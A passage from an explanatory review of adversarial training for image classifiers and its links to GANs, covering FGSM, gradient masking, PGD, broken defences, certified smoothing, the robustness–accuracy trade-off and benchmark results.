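Lin and colleagues also returned to training a one-step generator from scratch. They argued that GANs are unstable partly because the game does not specify which random input should produce which image. Suppose the random input is −1 or 1 and the data is −2 or 2. A generator that sends −1 to −2 and 1 to 2 reproduces the data perfectly, but so does one that sends −1 to 2 and 1 to −2. The discriminator cannot distinguish these generators, so training can drift between them.

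Their remedy is to add a loss equal to the average squared distance between the generator's input and its output. In the example, this loss is 1 for the first generator and 9 for the second, so it favors the first. The extra loss must fade during training, or it would keep the output too close to the noise. A standard transformer trained without the extra loss had an FID of over 170 after 20 passes through the data, while one trained with a well-chosen setting for it had an FID of about 54.

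After full training, their largest standard model reached an FID of 2.38 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels in a single step. A version with 112 layers reached 1.94, slightly better than the 2.02 of a four-step model with the same number of parameters and amount of compute. This suggests that one-step generators had been too shallow as well as badly trained. The standard model used 1.88 times as much training compute as AlphaFlow, a competing one-step method, and its FID was about 15% lower.

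In 2026 the group used the method to improve existing models. In *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) further trained SiT, a close relative of diffusion models, with a discriminator. This lowered its FID from 8.26 to 3.63 without guidance and from 2.06 to 1.53 with guidance. For another model, JiT, the FID with guidance fell only from 1.86 to 1.80. The discriminator seems to help most when guidance has not already removed the unrealistic images.

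Methods outside the GAN family have also become very good at one-step generation. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports that a method using a pretrained feature encoder reached an FID of 1.29 on the same benchmark, better than the adversarial flow models. Adversarial losses remain an option, and *RepFlow* (2026) lists them alongside distillation and methods that learn to jump directly from noise to data.

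Small differences in FID may not mean much at this level. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) found clear distortions in pictures from two one-step models with low FIDs. StyleGAN-XL, a 2022 GAN, scores 2.30, slightly better than the standard adversarial flow model, but its discriminator uses a classifier trained on ImageNet. FID also relies on such a classifier, and Huang and colleagues cite evidence that this overlap can improve the score without making the pictures look better to people.

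## What became of adversarial training for classifiers after 2014?

Adversarial training became the main defence for image classifiers, but only after researchers discovered that Goodfellow's one-step version could look much safer than it was. Training against many-step attacks has held up since 2017. However, it takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, and the best networks still misclassify about a quarter of slightly altered CIFAR-10 images. Goodfellow worked on several of the defences, including two that failed, and his view of the subject changed over that time.

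### One-step training on ImageNet

The 2014 experiments used handwritten digits. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio (2016) tried adversarial training on ImageNet with a much larger network, Inception v3. They made half the images in every training batch adversarial. They also chose the maximum perturbation size at random for each image, because a network trained with one fixed size resisted only perturbations of that size.

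Their attack was a variant of FGSM that moves an image towards the class the network scores as least likely. They avoided plain FGSM because of an effect they called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, and the change is so regular that a network can learn to identify the label from it. Networks trained with plain FGSM scored higher on attacked images than on ordinary ones. Goodfellow's 2014 digit classifier had the same fault, but it leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000 test digits, too few for anyone to notice.

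| Attack on ImageNet (budget 8/255) | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Many steps | 1.8% | 3.0% |

The training looked almost completely successful against the one-step attack but was almost worthless against a many-step attack with the same budget. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on many-step examples, but this took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

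They did find that many-step examples transferred poorly between networks, so an attacker who could not see a network's weights would do better with one-step examples made on another network. The trained network appeared to resist those, which gave them one reason for optimism.

### How one-step training misleads

It did not resist them well. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked the same network with a budget of 16/256. The error rate was 26.6% on one-step examples computed from the network's own gradient and 36.3% on examples computed on a different, undefended network. An attacker who knows everything about a network should do at least as well as one who knows nothing, so the network's own gradient had to be misleading.

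A network can achieve a low loss on one-step examples in two ways. It can become resistant to all small changes, or it can bend its loss near each training image so that the gradient there points in a useless direction. Suppose the loss depends on a single change $\delta$, which may lie between −0.5 and 0.5:

$$L(\delta) = 1 + \delta - 0.1\sin(20\delta)$$

The loss rises overall with $\delta$ and is highest at 0.5, where it is about 1.55. But the sine term makes the slope at $\delta=0$ equal to −1, so FGSM moves to −0.5, where the loss is only 0.45, less than for the unaltered input. If a training program measured only this attack, the model would seem highly resistant. An attacker who first jumps 0.25 in either direction finds a slope of about +0.43, which correctly points toward 0.5.

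When Tramèr and colleagues made such a jump before their single gradient step, the error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. The trained network's gradient had not faded; it was longer on average than an ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10). But it pointed in a direction that didn't help the attack, a problem called gradient masking. Their paper relates this to reward hacking, which Goodfellow returned to in 2025.

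As a remedy, the paper proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the adversarial examples from other networks with fixed weights. The network in training cannot weaken those examples by changing its own loss surface. The group then tested the trained network on adversarial examples from networks not used in its training. For Inception v3, the worst error rate fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, while the error rate on unaltered images rose from 22.0% to 24.2%. The method did not protect against many-step attacks by someone who had the network's weights.

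Google Brain tested such defences in a public contest at NIPS 2017, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. A network from the ensemble paper placed first of 70 in the opening round, and most of the final entries built on it. The winning entry averaged 95.3% accuracy over all the attacks but only 11.8% against some of them. Worst-case accuracy is the better guide to security, because a real attacker would choose the attack that works. Another entry had the best worst-case accuracy, 53.6%.

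### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues made many-step training work, a month after the ensemble paper. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes an image $x$ with label $y$ as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget $\varepsilon$ of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current, already altered image.
3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
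4. If a pixel is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, set it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from the second step.

As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the return to the permitted range, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

For CIFAR-10, Mądry's group let the attack change each pixel value by at most 8, in steps of 2, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. If a pixel's original value is 100 and the attack starts it at 105, two upward steps would bring it to 109, so the attack sets it to 108. If the gradient later reverses, the pixel can move down again, which a one-step attack cannot do. The group trained on the altered images alone, whereas Goodfellow had mixed them with unaltered ones.

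Since PGD can miss the highest loss within the budget, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many points far apart, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, and that a network resistant to PGD would therefore resist all such attacks.

The size of the network also affected whether adversarial training worked. Small networks trained against PGD ended up assigning every image to the same class, even though ordinary training worked on the same networks. This fits Kurakin's guess about why many-step training had failed on ImageNet.

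| Attack | Accuracy on MNIST (budget 0.3) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (budget 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The MNIST result is less impressive than it looks. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that turning every pixel fully black or fully white before classifying the digit gives similar resistance without adversarial training. If an attack can change each pixel by at most 0.3, a black pixel at 0 can only rise to 0.3, and rounding returns it to 0. No such shortcut exists for colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network lost about half its accuracy under attack, and it was about eight points less accurate on unaltered images than an ordinary network of the same design.

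### Defences that hid their gradients

Many other defences appeared at this time, and most seemed to beat PGD. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine that had just been accepted at ICLR, a leading conference. Seven relied on breaking the attacker's gradient. Some processed the image with an operation that has no useful derivative, some added randomness, and others ran such a long chain of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. The adversarial examples still existed, but gradient-based attacks could not find them.

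Athalye and colleagues replaced the troublesome operations with smooth approximations when computing the gradient, or averaged the gradient over the randomness. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially, within the limits the defenders had set. One of the six was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Goodfellow had co-written the paper that proposed it. Without added adversarial training, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack fell to 0%. The two defences without broken gradients were forms of adversarial training. Mądry's kept 47% accuracy, in line with the figure his group had reported.

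The paper also lists warning signs of masked gradients. One is that a one-step attack beats a many-step one. Another is that examples made on another network beat those made on the network itself, as happened with Kurakin's network. A third is that accuracy stays high even with an enormous budget. Mądry and colleagues had noticed a 2015 paper that reported 70% accuracy with a budget of 0.7, although 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same grey. Researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that the signs do not cover every case, as Athalye's group had itself warned.

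Adversarial logit pairing failed in the same year. A logit is the raw score a network computes for a class before converting the scores into probabilities. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a term to the loss that penalizes differences between the logits for an image and those for its adversarial version. They reported that accuracy on ImageNet under PGD rose from 1.5% to 27.9%, the best result at the time. Adversarial examples made with the new network also cut the accuracy of a network trained with ensemble adversarial training from 66.6% to 47.1%.

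Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced the defence's accuracy to 0.6% under the same rules. The researchers who proposed logit pairing had cited Athalye's earlier work, so they knew of the danger. Defenders are at a disadvantage because one successful attack refutes a defence, however many attacks it has survived.

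Shared tools have made weak tests less common. In 2016, Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot started CleverHans, a library of standard attacks that researchers can run on their own models. *RobustBench*, a later project by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks defences. It excludes those that use randomness or run an optimisation inside the classifier, unless they come with a proof, because such features often only make the gradient harder to follow. It tests the rest with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. According to *RobustBench*, one large study using AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for almost all the defences it tested.

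### Defences with a proof

A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit can alter the answer. The best-known method for large images is randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the most common label wins. If the winning label has a share of at least $p$, above one half, no change of length less than

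$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can make another label win. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.977$, it is 2, and $R$ is 0.5. In practice the program estimates $p$ from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for changes of length up to 0.5. This proof is worth having, but it covers far smaller attacks than adversarially trained networks face in ordinary tests. Those tests usually allow every value of a 224-by-224 colour image to change by up to 4/255, a change of length up to 6.1, about twelve times the certified limit.

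### The cost in ordinary accuracy

In 2014, adversarial training had made a digit classifier slightly more accurate on unaltered digits, but when Kurakin and colleagues tried it on ImageNet, accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly. They suggested that adversarial training constrains a network much as a penalty on large weights does. This helps when the network overfits a small data set but hurts when it already underfits a large one.

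*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, by Dimitris Tsipras, Mądry and three colleagues, gave a deeper reason in 2019, using a simple model of the data. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Another 900 weak features are each random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.1 towards the label. Any weak feature alone is nearly useless, but the average of all 900 has the same sign as the label 99.87% of the time. An adversary who can change each feature by 0.2 can shift that average to the wrong side, and the accuracy of a classifier that uses the average drops to 0.13%. The same change is too small to reverse the strong feature.

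| Classifier uses | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The 900 weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% |

A classifier in this model has to give up nearly five points of ordinary accuracy to become robust, however much data it trains on. The weak features are what Ilyas and colleagues called non-robust features. This trade-off depends on the strong feature being wrong 5% of the time. If it were always right, one classifier could have both perfect accuracy and perfect robustness. The model shows that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but not whether it is unavoidable for photographs, in which people recognise most objects easily.

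TRADES, a method from the same year by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues, treats the trade-off as something to adjust. It splits the error under attack into two parts, the images that a network gets wrong anyway and those that it gets right until someone alters them. The RobustBench tables list a TRADES network with 84.92% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 53.08% under attack. Its total error under attack, 46.92%, therefore consists of 15.08% ordinary mistakes and 31.84% mistakes due to the attack. TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

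$$L(f(x),y) + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ stands for the network's probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second penalises the network if a permitted change to the input can alter its output a lot. A larger $\beta$ makes the network more robust but less accurate. The second term resembles logit pairing, but TRADES has held up against later attacks.

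Tianyu Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that the usual definition of robustness creates part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy. Under that definition, a network must give the same output everywhere within the budget, even where the correct probabilities change, such as near the border between two classes. With a different definition, they reached 89.01% accuracy on unaltered images and 63.35% under attack. Mixed classifiers lose even less accuracy; MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, reaches 95.19% on unaltered images and 69.71% under attack in the RobustBench tables.

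The accuracy gap has narrowed but not closed. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. With a per-pixel budget, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. About half the comparisons use a related design because no figure exists for the exact one, but every ImageNet match is exact. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) tests its method against nine others from the previous five years.

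### How robust are the best networks?

On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the best network in the RobustBench tables has 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% without an attack. On ImageNet, with a smaller budget of 4/255, the best network has 59.68% accuracy under attack and 78.62% without an attack. Ordinary networks score 0% under attack on both datasets.

The tables omit some results. In 2024 a far larger network, trained on web-scale data, beat the ImageNet record of the time by 11.4 points, which would put it at about 71%. Some published figures are also higher than those in the tables. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) modified networks after training to suppress small variations in their internal features, and reported 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. RobustBench lists these networks at 73.10% and 58.92%, probably because it uses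 the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. Both listed figures are below those of the best unmodified networks.

The 73.71% network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether more computing power would solve the problem. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million images from generative models, and fitted a curve to the results:

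$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$L$ is the loss, which combines performance with and without an attack. $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. As the network and the data grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but $E$ remains. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the generated images are.

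The curve levels off at about 90% accuracy under attack, even with unlimited perfect data. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. The researchers' best network had used just over $10^{21}$. Extrapolating across nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, and the estimate assumes that nobody finds a better method, but it suggests that size alone will not be enough.

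Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network. In this small trial, people also scored only about 90%. Roughly a tenth of the attacked images had changed so much that the original label no longer described them well. A picture labeled "horse", for example, no longer looked like a horse. If that estimate is right, a network could get a perfect score on this benchmark only by disagreeing with people, and the attack needs a better definition.

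Robust networks do not necessarily classify images as people do, either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four of the best robust ImageNet classifiers and looked for images on which two of them confidently disagreed. They searched BigGAN's outputs to keep the images fairly natural. They made 1,008 images and asked 60 people to choose between the two classifiers' labels.

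Each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time on images made so that it and another classifier would disagree. The average has to be 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers is right by human standards on every such image. A more informative test used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks that are robust to small changes therefore still classify images differently from people, though these images were chosen to be difficult for networks of this kind.

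### Goodfellow's change of mind

When Goodfellow began studying adversarial examples, he hoped to close this gap. He told Lex Fridman in a 2019 interview that he had first seen them as evidence of a big problem in machine learning, because people did not make the same mistakes. By 2019 he thought of them more as a "security liability" than as a sign of something uniquely wrong with machines.

He also expected adversarial training to do less for ordinary accuracy. He and others had repeated the 2014 gain several times on MNIST with weak attacks, but it had not carried over to other data sets or to training against stronger attacks. In his experience, resisting a really strong adversary meant giving up some of that accuracy. This was a fair reading of the evidence from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and Bunzel's comparison seven years later supports it.

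Goodfellow also told Fridman that most of the research was not aimed at a particular application. He could think of some, such as a trading program that a rival wants to trick into bad trades, or a phone that obeys spoken commands. By 2019 attackers could make a recording that sounded to a person like normal speech with some rustling in the background, but that the phone recognized as a different sentence.

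He had made the criticism at length the year before in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, with Justin Gilmer as first author. The paper argues that hardly any real attackers need to keep their changes too small to see. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and a spammer can write a new message. Small perturbations may be a useful test problem, but the paper objects to presenting resistance to them as security. The objection applies to much of Goodfellow's own work, including FGSM.

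In March 2019 he proposed another direction in *A Research Agenda: Dynamic Models to Defend Against Correlated Attacks*. Ordinary accuracy figures rest on the assumption that each input arrives independently of the others. An attacker can break that assumption without altering any image. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of photographs. The attacker can try photographs until the classifier gets one wrong, which takes about 100 attempts on average, and then submit that photograph repeatedly, so that the classifier is wrong every time.

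Adversarial training cannot prevent this unless it removes every mistake, because a fixed network always gives the same answer to the same input. Goodfellow suggested dynamic models, which change each time they run, so that a mistake found once does not keep working. He demonstrated the idea with a simple attack and a simple defence, and said the defence was not ready for real use. The lesson of 2018 also gives reason for caution, because randomness had been one way defences hid their gradients, and RobustBench excludes most randomised defences. Testing a dynamic model would require measuring repeated attacks as well as single ones.

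## Where have the two lines been combined?

Researchers have trained GAN discriminators to resist adversarial examples, generated images with adversarially trained classifiers, and used generative models to attack and defend classifiers. Goodfellow also took part in work that used both ideas to learn from few labels. The clearest lasting benefit has come from using generative models to produce extra training data for robust classifiers, though this data now comes from diffusion models instead of GANs.

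### Adversarial examples for discriminators

A GAN's discriminator is a classifier with two classes, so it should have adversarial examples like any other classifier. The 2014 GAN paper warned that these examples could make training inefficient, yet GANs usually produce pictures rather than meaningless noise that the discriminator rates highly.

One reason is that an attacker starts from a real image and computes a separate change for it. A generator has no real image to hide a change in, and it must turn every random input into a sample using the same weights. The generator's design also favours output that looks like a picture. In his interview with Lex Fridman, Goodfellow mentioned *Deep Image Prior*, a paper showing that a convolutional network can fill in missing parts of an image without first learning from other images.

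The discriminator also keeps learning, so a meaningless pattern does not get a high rating for long. A fixed network can keep giving such a pattern a high rating. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) introduced the Inception score, which is computed with a fixed classifier. They cautioned that optimising the score directly "will lead to the generation of adversarial examples", and that it should be used only to evaluate models trained in some other way.

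Even a discriminator that is still training can classify nearly identical images differently. *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training* looked for pairs of generated images less than 0.1 apart, one of which the discriminator classified as real and the other as fake. Several kinds of GAN trained on CIFAR-10 often produced such pairs, and their frequency fluctuated during training. Some of the pairs may be harmless, because a discriminator near equilibrium rates everything close to 0.5 and a trivial difference can change its classification.

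Liu and Hsieh (2018), in *Rob-GAN*, argued that these weak spots slow training down. When the discriminator learns to reject one adversarial pattern, the generator easily finds another, and the game never settles. They supported this with a bound. Let $L_D$ be the steepest slope of the discriminator and $L_G$ the fastest rate at which samples change with the generator's weights. To raise a sample's rating from about 0 to about 1 in one update, the weights must move by at least

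$$\frac{1}{L_D L_G}$$

If $L_G$ is 1 and $L_D$ is 100, a step of 0.01 may be enough, and the pictures will hardly change. If $L_D$ is 1 instead, the step must be at least 1. The bound gives only the smallest step that could work, and training may take a larger one, so the bound makes their hypothesis plausible but doesn't prove it.

Gradient penalties and spectral normalisation limit the discriminator's slope. Liu and Hsieh thought that a strict limit everywhere restricts the network too much, and they wanted to limit the slope only near real images. In Rob-GAN, a PGD attack alters each real image before it reaches the discriminator, but generated images are left unaltered. The discriminator must still recognise the altered images as real and name their class.

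Liu and Hsieh tested Rob-GAN on 143 classes of ImageNet against a leading GAN that used spectral normalisation. Rob-GAN reached a higher Inception score within 25 passes through the data at 64 by 64 pixels, and within 50 passes at 128 by 128. They reported that adding the attacker made training converge three to seven times faster. The attacker also sped up training with their improved loss, which no longer required the discriminator to classify bad generated pictures.

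Zhou and Krähenbühl (2019), in *Don't Let Your Discriminator Be Fooled*, attacked the generated images instead. They penalised the discriminator if a small change $v$ to a sample could alter its output:

$$\rho(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\max_{\|v\|<\delta}\big(D(G(z)) - D(G(z)+v)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the raw score. The penalty is a form of logit pairing, a defence that Goodfellow had proposed for classifiers and that soon failed. That failure matters less in a GAN, because the penalty is meant to give the generator a smooth signal, not to stop a determined attacker.

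They also proved that a robust discriminator gives the generator a smooth objective for any of the common GAN losses. Suppose slightly changing the generator's samples alters the discriminator's average loss by less than $\varepsilon$. The old discriminator then does almost as well against the changed samples, and the best new discriminator does at least as well as the old one. The generator's objective therefore cannot fall by $\varepsilon$ or more, and the same argument in reverse shows it cannot rise by that much either. When all the data are at one point and all the samples are at another, the original GAN loss is flat, but a robust discriminator gives it a slope towards the data. The Wasserstein distance is therefore only one way to get a useful slope.

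Their experiments on CIFAR-10 gave these FID scores (lower is better):

| GAN loss | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Adversarial penalty | Adversarial penalty on internal features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.25 | 30.22 | 24.06 | 24.50 |
| Least squares | 32.03 | 29.72 | 27.42 | 25.22 |
| Wasserstein | 41.58 | 26.20 | 28.42 | 24.90 |

The adversarial penalty lowered the original GAN's FID by about ten points, and the gradient penalty lowered it by four. With the Wasserstein loss, for which Gulrajani's group had designed the gradient penalty, the simple adversarial penalty did worse. A stronger version, which also keeps the discriminator's last hidden layer steady, gave the best result with that loss and in more than two thirds of 55 randomly chosen training set-ups.

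*A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training* moves each real and generated image one step in a direction that makes the discriminator's outputs for the two kinds more alike. This improved the FID of an existing GAN by 10.5% to 13.2% on three data sets. The paper also connects this method to gradient penalties. Moving a real image by $-\varepsilon$ times the gradient of the discriminator's score lowers the score by about $\varepsilon$ times the squared length of that gradient. Training the discriminator to keep its score high on the moved image therefore penalises large gradients, as long as it rates the real image above the average generated one. The $R_1$ penalty in R3GAN, a recent GAN, has almost the same effect, so R3GAN already contains something close to one-step adversarial training of its discriminator.

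### Making pictures with a robust classifier

Changing an image's pixels to raise an ordinary classifier's score for another class can change the label while the image still looks the same to a person. If the classifier has been adversarially trained, the same process visibly changes the image to resemble that class. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar et al. (2019) used this to generate images without a generator or a discriminator. They trained one robust classifier per data set, then repeatedly changed the pixels of a starting image to raise the score of the class they wanted. They used the same procedure to fill in missing parts of photographs, sharpen small images and turn one kind of object into another.

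The two-pixel example of boundary tilting shows why robustness matters. The first pixel separates cats (0.8) from dogs (0.2), but the fragile classifier gives a hundred times as much weight to the second, which is always close to 0.5. The fragile classifier's gradient therefore points almost entirely along the second pixel. Raising that pixel by slightly more than 0.003 changes the answer for a typical dog, at (0.2, 0.5), to "cat", though the picture still looks like a dog. A robust classifier with the score $x_1-0.5$ has a gradient along the first pixel only. Following this gradient raises the first pixel past 0.5 to 0.8, where the picture is a typical cat.

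Researchers disagree about how this works in large networks. *MAGIC* (2022), which edits images using a robust classifier and a mask, reports two proposals. One is that adversarial training makes the network learn higher-level features, from which an image can be recovered. The other is that it keeps gradients close to the set of natural images. *MAGIC* trains its network with a small perturbation budget so that the network can both edit images and classify them accurately.

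Gradients from robust classifiers also help diffusion models. Dhariwal and Nichol had to scale up their classifier's gradient by a factor of up to ten before guidance produced recognisable objects. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) replaced that classifier with an adversarially trained one that works on noisy images. From the same starting noise and class, guidance from the robust classifier produced better images.

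### Classifiers as energy-based models

Some researchers explain this ability by treating a classifier as an energy-based model. Such a model gives every image a number called its energy, and a lower energy means a more probable image. Boltzmann machines are an older example. A classifier with logits $l_1,\dots,l_K$ can supply an energy through the sum

$$Z(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\,l_k(x)}, \qquad \text{energy}(x) = -\log Z(x)$$

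With two classes and logits of 2 and 1, $Z$ is about 10.1 and the first class has a probability of 73%. Adding 3 to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes $Z$ about 20 times larger. Ordinary classifier training depends only on the differences between logits, so $Z$ can be used to represent how likely the whole image is.

Salimans and colleagues had already used this freedom in 2016. They built a classifier that was also a GAN's discriminator, with $D(x)=Z(x)/(Z(x)+1)$, which is 0.91 for the logits above. At the optimum, $Z(x)$ is the probability density of real data at $x$ divided by the density of generated data at $x$.

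In 2019 Will Grathwohl and colleagues dropped the generator and trained $Z$ to be proportional to the density of real images. Their joint energy-based model, JEM, classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and generated images with an FID of 38.4. It was also harder to attack than an ordinary classifier. But training it required sampling with a Markov chain, which GANs were meant to avoid, and was often unstable.

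Yao Zhu and colleagues connected this to adversarial training in 2021. They found that adversarial training makes a classifier's energy low and flat around real images, although it was not designed to. That would explain why following the gradient of a robust classifier leads towards realistic images.

A 2025 method by Xuwang Yin and colleagues trains one network both to classify images robustly and to generate them. It uses ordinary adversarial training for classification. For generation, the network learns to distinguish real images from images made by running PGD on its own energy, which replaces JEM's unstable sampling. This part of the training resembles a GAN with an attack in place of the generator. Yin's group reported better ImageNet images than BigGAN's when they tuned the network for generation, and more robustness than earlier combined models when they tuned it for classification.

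### Generative models as attackers and defenders

In AdvGAN, from 2018, Chaowei Xiao and colleagues trained a generator to take an image and output a small change to it, instead of a whole picture. Training favours changes that cause a target classifier to make mistakes, and uses a discriminator to keep the altered images realistic. Once trained, the generator can attack a new image in one pass, without computing the classifier's gradient. AdvGAN was the best attack at the time on Mądry's public MNIST challenge, where attackers could not see the network's weights. It reduced accuracy only to 92.76%, so the defence was also strong.

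In 2018, Yang Song and colleagues used a GAN to generate adversarial examples from scratch instead of altering existing images. They chose a class, such as the digit 3, and searched the GAN's random inputs for one that produced a 3 the target classifier got wrong. A second classifier kept the search from drifting to another digit, and people checked the results. Adversarial training and certified defences gave little protection because they cover only small changes to existing images. The same year, Goodfellow co-wrote a proposal for a contest on such "unrestricted" examples, in which attackers could submit any picture that was clearly a bird or a bicycle.

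Defense-GAN used a generator for protection. Before classifying an image $x$, it searches for the closest picture that a GAN can produce:

$$\min_z \|x - G(z)\|^2$$

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa proposed Defense-GAN in 2018. It searches for a generator output $G(z)$ close to the input $x$, then classifies $G(z)$ instead of $x$. They expected the search to remove any perturbation because the generator had learned only from clean images.

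Athalye's group found that the generator itself could produce adversarial examples, pictures $G(z)$ that looked almost the same as a correctly classified digit but got a different label. A perfect search would return such a picture unchanged, so the defence fails in principle. The real search is imperfect and sometimes moves the image away, which gave some accidental protection. Their practical attack succeeded on 45% of MNIST digits, and Defense-GAN was the only one of the seven defences with hidden gradients that they did not break completely.

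Goodfellow had given reasons to expect this in his October 2016 lecture slides, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*. He listed generative pretraining and removing perturbations with an autoencoder among the defences that had failed. Another slide shows two generative models that fit the same data about equally well but place the boundary between the classes very differently, so learning what images look like is not enough to determine the right labels for the rare images between the classes.

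### Generated images as training data

Generators have been much more useful as a source of training data. Liu and Hsieh noticed that an adversarially trained network resisted attacks on its training images far better than attacks on new ones. During training, the slope of the loss stayed low around the training images but kept growing around test images. Adversarial training protects a small region around each training image, so a limited data set leaves most other images unprotected. Liu and Hsieh therefore added a GAN's samples to the training set and made adversarial examples from those too.

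On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under a strong PGD attack from 29.6% to 36.4%. On their ImageNet subset, with perturbations limited to about 4/255, it rose from 8.3% to 13.7%. Accuracy on unaltered images also improved, from 20% to 32%, though both figures are low.

Goodfellow was sceptical of using GANs to enlarge a classifier's training set. When Fridman asked him about it in 2019, he said, "I've never heard of that particular approach working". He saw no reason why a GAN should generalise better than a classifier trained on the same images, but he thought it might generalise differently and suggested combining samples from many generative models. His doubt was about ordinary accuracy, whereas generated data turned out to help robustness most.

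In 2021 Sven Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind compared several generative models as sources of data for adversarial training and found that samples from a diffusion model helped most. Their best network reached 66.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, about nine points above the previous record without extra real images. Even random images drawn from a bell-shaped distribution helped a little, so realism doesn't fully explain the benefit. Two years later Zekai Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% with a better diffusion model. The network that now leads RobustBench, with 73.71%, was also trained on generated images.

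Diffusion models probably replaced GANs as the source of generated images for adversarial training because they cover more of the training data. If a generator leaves out some kinds of image, adversarial training on its output cannot make a classifier robust to small changes in those images.

### Learning from few labels

Labels are expensive because people usually have to supply them, but unlabelled images are plentiful. Semi-supervised learning therefore uses a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones. By 2016 one group of researchers had adapted GANs to it and another had adapted the work on adversarial examples. Goodfellow worked with both groups.

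Salimans and colleagues gave a GAN's discriminator one output for each real class and one more for generated images, which makes eleven for CIFAR-10. The network is trained to put a labelled image in its own class, a generated image in the eleventh, and an unlabelled real image in any of the first ten. If it gives an unlabelled image probabilities of 0.5 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.2 for "generated", the loss is $-\log 0.8$, or 0.22, however the 0.8 is divided between "cat" and "dog". Learning to tell real images from generated ones is meant to teach the network features that also help to separate the classes.

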